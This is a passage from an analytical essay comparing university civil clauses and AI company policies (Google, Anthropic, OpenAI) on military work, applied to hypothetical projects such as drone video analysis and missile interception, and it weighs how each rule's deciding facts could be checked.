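The rules differ in more than how close to killing they allow the work to come. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), an interview study, found no industry standard for ethical military work, but most interviewees who defined it described a spectrum from commercial applications to lethal effects. A rule that followed this spectrum would permit everything up to some point and forbid everything beyond it. Google's list comes fairly close. Anthropic's policy doesn't, because it forbids translating messages but is unclear about drone video, which is nearer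 to a strike. OpenAI's principles don't either, because they permit a weapon that fires by itself at missiles but leave it unclear whether work on the location records is allowed. The rules also protect privacy and open research, which don't fall on the spectrum.

### Spare parts and the Navy's money

The spare-parts forecast is the most ordinary of the eight projects, but Darmstadt's clause forbids it because research must "serve civilian purposes", and keeping fighter jets in the air is not a civilian purpose. TU Darmstadt's notes accept some military purposes, including "supply", but they define supply as maintaining and developing "(civilian) infrastructures with military aid". That definition would cover army engineers who repair a town's water pipes but not mechanics who repair a bomber.

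The German text, which Hochschulen für den Frieden reprints, is slightly softer than the official English. It says research "should" serve civilian purposes, which leaves some room for exceptions, but a routine maintenance contract is hardly exceptional.

Anthropic's policy permits the forecast for a jet's fuel pump because its ban covers the "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", and the pump isn't a weapons functionality. A forecast for bomb-release gear would be a harder case.

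The two universities also differ on the Navy-funded project to find a ship's position from small variations in the earth's magnetic field. Stanford would accept it because the Navy allows publication, unless the work depended on controlled data that some members of the group couldn't see. At Darmstadt the Navy's money could be enough to rule the project out, but the verdict is unclear. The notes say that if a defense ministry finances even number theory, "the purpose of research would be military", but elsewhere they say that a military client isn't by itself a reason to exclude a project.

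Such cases have come up in practice. Humanistische Union's *Kriegsrelevante Forschung an deutschen Universitäten* reports that in November 2013 the public learned that the Pentagon had paid for research at several German universities, including some with civil clauses. Bremen's student council, the Studierendenrat der Universität Bremen (2013), responded that nobody could regard military-funded research as independent basic research, and that the university should reject such money categorically. That rule would easily settle the navigation case. It would also exclude military-funded number theory, which seems a lot to give up for clarity unless the aim is to keep the military's money out of the university.

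### Intercepted messages

Anthropic's public policy forbids translating the messages, even though the company supports foreign intelligence work. The policy bans targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their "communications", and intelligence agencies don't ask the people they monitor for consent. OpenAI's principles permit the translation because they do not "categorically exclude" intelligence operations and their surveillance ban covers only domestic use.

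The results under Anthropic's rules would change with a government contract. The two limits the company sought from the Pentagon, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, would not prohibit the translation or a strike list that officers approve.

*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave, doesn't govern military deployments. It cites Anthropic's statement to Time that the company has "some models built for specialized uses that don't fully fit this constitution". Anthropic's column is therefore a good guide for a private translation firm but a poor one for the National Security Agency.

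### Drone video

The drone video comes close to a real case, since Google wrote its list after the dispute over Project Maven. A company representative told The Verge that Google would probably have stayed out of Maven if the principles had existed earlier, because the project was too close for comfort. Yet The Verge observed that the list would hypothetically have permitted the work, because its purpose was "non-offensive". Staying out would probably have been sensible, but an engineer could not have predicted that decision from the list.

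Google's decisions are even harder to predict because its principles also require reviewers to consider whether the company is providing a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or developing a custom solution. Google might therefore decide differently about an army that used its ordinary image-labeling service than about one that ordered a custom system, even if both produced identical labels.

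Anthropic's policy is unclear here for another reason. Its ban on tracking people extends to "their property" and mentions "battlefield management". Following one truck across a valley for an hour fits that description, but labeling every truck in a single frame may not, because it doesn't follow anyone.

### Missile interception

Whether Google's list permits work on missile interception depends on how one clause is read. The list rules out "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. If the injury clause describes only the "other technologies", Google may not work on any weapon. If it also describes the weapons, Google may work on an interceptor, because an interceptor destroys a missile with nobody aboard.

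Fortune (2018) adopted the second reading and complained that it was unclear which weapons Google meant. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, favored the first in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), writing that Google would not support the use of AI for "weaponized systems". The statement in the principles that Google is "not developing AI for use in weapons" also supports the broad ban. Google could have avoided the ambiguity by adding a comma or a second sentence.

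Anthropic's text is clearer and stricter. Its ban on destructive force covers the interceptor even though the missile it would destroy has no one aboard. It looks odd for a rule meant to prevent harm to forbid protecting an apartment block. In practice the ban does little harm, since few private customers have a legitimate reason to build interceptors and a government can negotiate other terms.

OpenAI's principles permit the system because a ship's crew can set the required limits on target, area and duration before switching on the gun.

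Darmstadt's notes give grounds for both allowing and forbidding an interceptor. An acceptable protective purpose can include "preventing losses in the civilian population", which is why cities want interceptors. But "immediate defence" covers only the kind of weapon that police forces need. A 2026 civil clause from THGA, an engineering university in Bochum, is easier to apply. It doesn't exclude measures to protect against threats if they are lawful and serve to keep the peace, so an interceptor would probably be allowed.

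### Why some verdicts are unclear

Two of the verdicts under Stanford's openness rule are unclear because facts are missing. Reading the Air Force contract would show whether it bars foreign students from the repair records. The location records aren't classified, so the rule could permit the project that uses them if the whole group could use the data and publish its methods. The rule lets researchers protect the privacy of the people they study but doesn't prohibit profiling them, so another university rule would have to do that.

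OpenAI's unclear verdicts also depend on missing facts, but these are much harder to get. For the strike list, a reviewer needs to know whether officers really consider the targets. For the swarm, the reviewer needs to know how much the order leaves the software to decide. "Attack the two trucks at the bridge" leaves it little, but "clear the valley" lets it choose the targets. For the location records, someone has to decide whether the office's limits are strict enough to keep the monitoring from being "unconstrained".

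More facts wouldn't help much with Google's list, because two of its unclear verdicts depend on "internationally accepted norms" of surveillance. Governments still dispute those norms, as Peter Asaro, a scholar who organized a letter against Project Maven, pointed out in Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*. Google's count could also be five if an officer's approval means the strike list is only indirect help.

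Darmstadt's clause leaves questions open partly by design. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), researchers at the university, explain in their chapter *Creative Uses of IT* that civil clauses don't prevent all military-related research but offer questions for discussion, and that interpretations can change over time and differ between institutions. Another committee could therefore fill in Darmstadt's column differently without making a mistake. TU Berlin's rule puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so the navigation group would need evidence of civilian demand. It could probably get this from shipping companies worried about jamming.

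A rule can have few unclear verdicts without being good. The "any lawful use" rule has only one, because it permits the other seven projects. Its verdict on the location records is unclear because the law on purchased data is unsettled.

### What each rule needs to know

Even a clear rule is of little use if nobody can check the fact it depends on. The next table lists that fact for each rule and who can observe it.

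| Rule | Deciding fact | Who can observe it | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TU Darmstadt | Purpose, with the funder as evidence | The researcher, and the ethics committee if someone consults it | During planning | Low for the checklist, higher for a committee review |
| Stanford | Freedom to publish and take part | Staff who read the contract | Before signing | Low |
| Google, 2018 | Purpose and likely injury | Company reviewers, mostly from the customer's account | Before the work starts | Moderate, and the forecast may be wrong |
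| Anthropic | The activity requested | The company, if it can see the requests | During use | Low per request on its own servers |
| OpenAI | The human role, or the limits on surveillance | People with access to the operation | During use | High |
| Any lawful use | Legality | Government lawyers, and occasionally a court | Before use, or years later in court | Low for the supplier, high for anyone who sues |

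The funder's identity is the easiest of these facts to check. Darmstadt's notes refer researchers to a public database from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that shows how much of a company's production is arms. The researchers' intentions are harder to check, because the committee has to judge them from the proposal.

Reviewers at Stanford have an easier job. The university's checklist includes questions such as whether a project involves meetings that only US citizens may attend or forbids hiring foreigners. A staff member can answer from the documents in a few minutes, and a "yes" means contacting a named official. A dishonest sponsor could put the restriction in a side agreement, but then the researchers would have to hide it too.

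Google's reviewers had to predict what a customer would do, and they worked for the company that wanted the sale. EFF's *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018) objected that Google had not committed to independent and transparent review. Outside reviewers would have had less reason to be optimistic, though their predictions might not have been more accurate.

A rule about activities suits the way AI companies normally enforce their terms. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a comparison of developers' policies, companies limit a user's queries or ban the account. A developer can do this when someone requests fire-control code on its own service, but not when an officer approves a strike list without reading it.

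Anthropic's requirements for civilian machines suggest how to make the human role easier to check. If Claude steers a drone or robot near people without a human approving its commands, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection, and something other than the model must enforce limits on its speed or area. An inspector can test these requirements in an afternoon by pressing the stop button and unplugging the network. OpenAI could ask for similar tests before supplying software for a swarm. The tests would show that an officer can intervene, but not whether the officer is paying attention.

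Checking legality takes the supplier no effort, since the Pentagon's lawyers do it. But legality is the hardest of these facts for outsiders to establish, because people profiled in secret rarely know they could sue.
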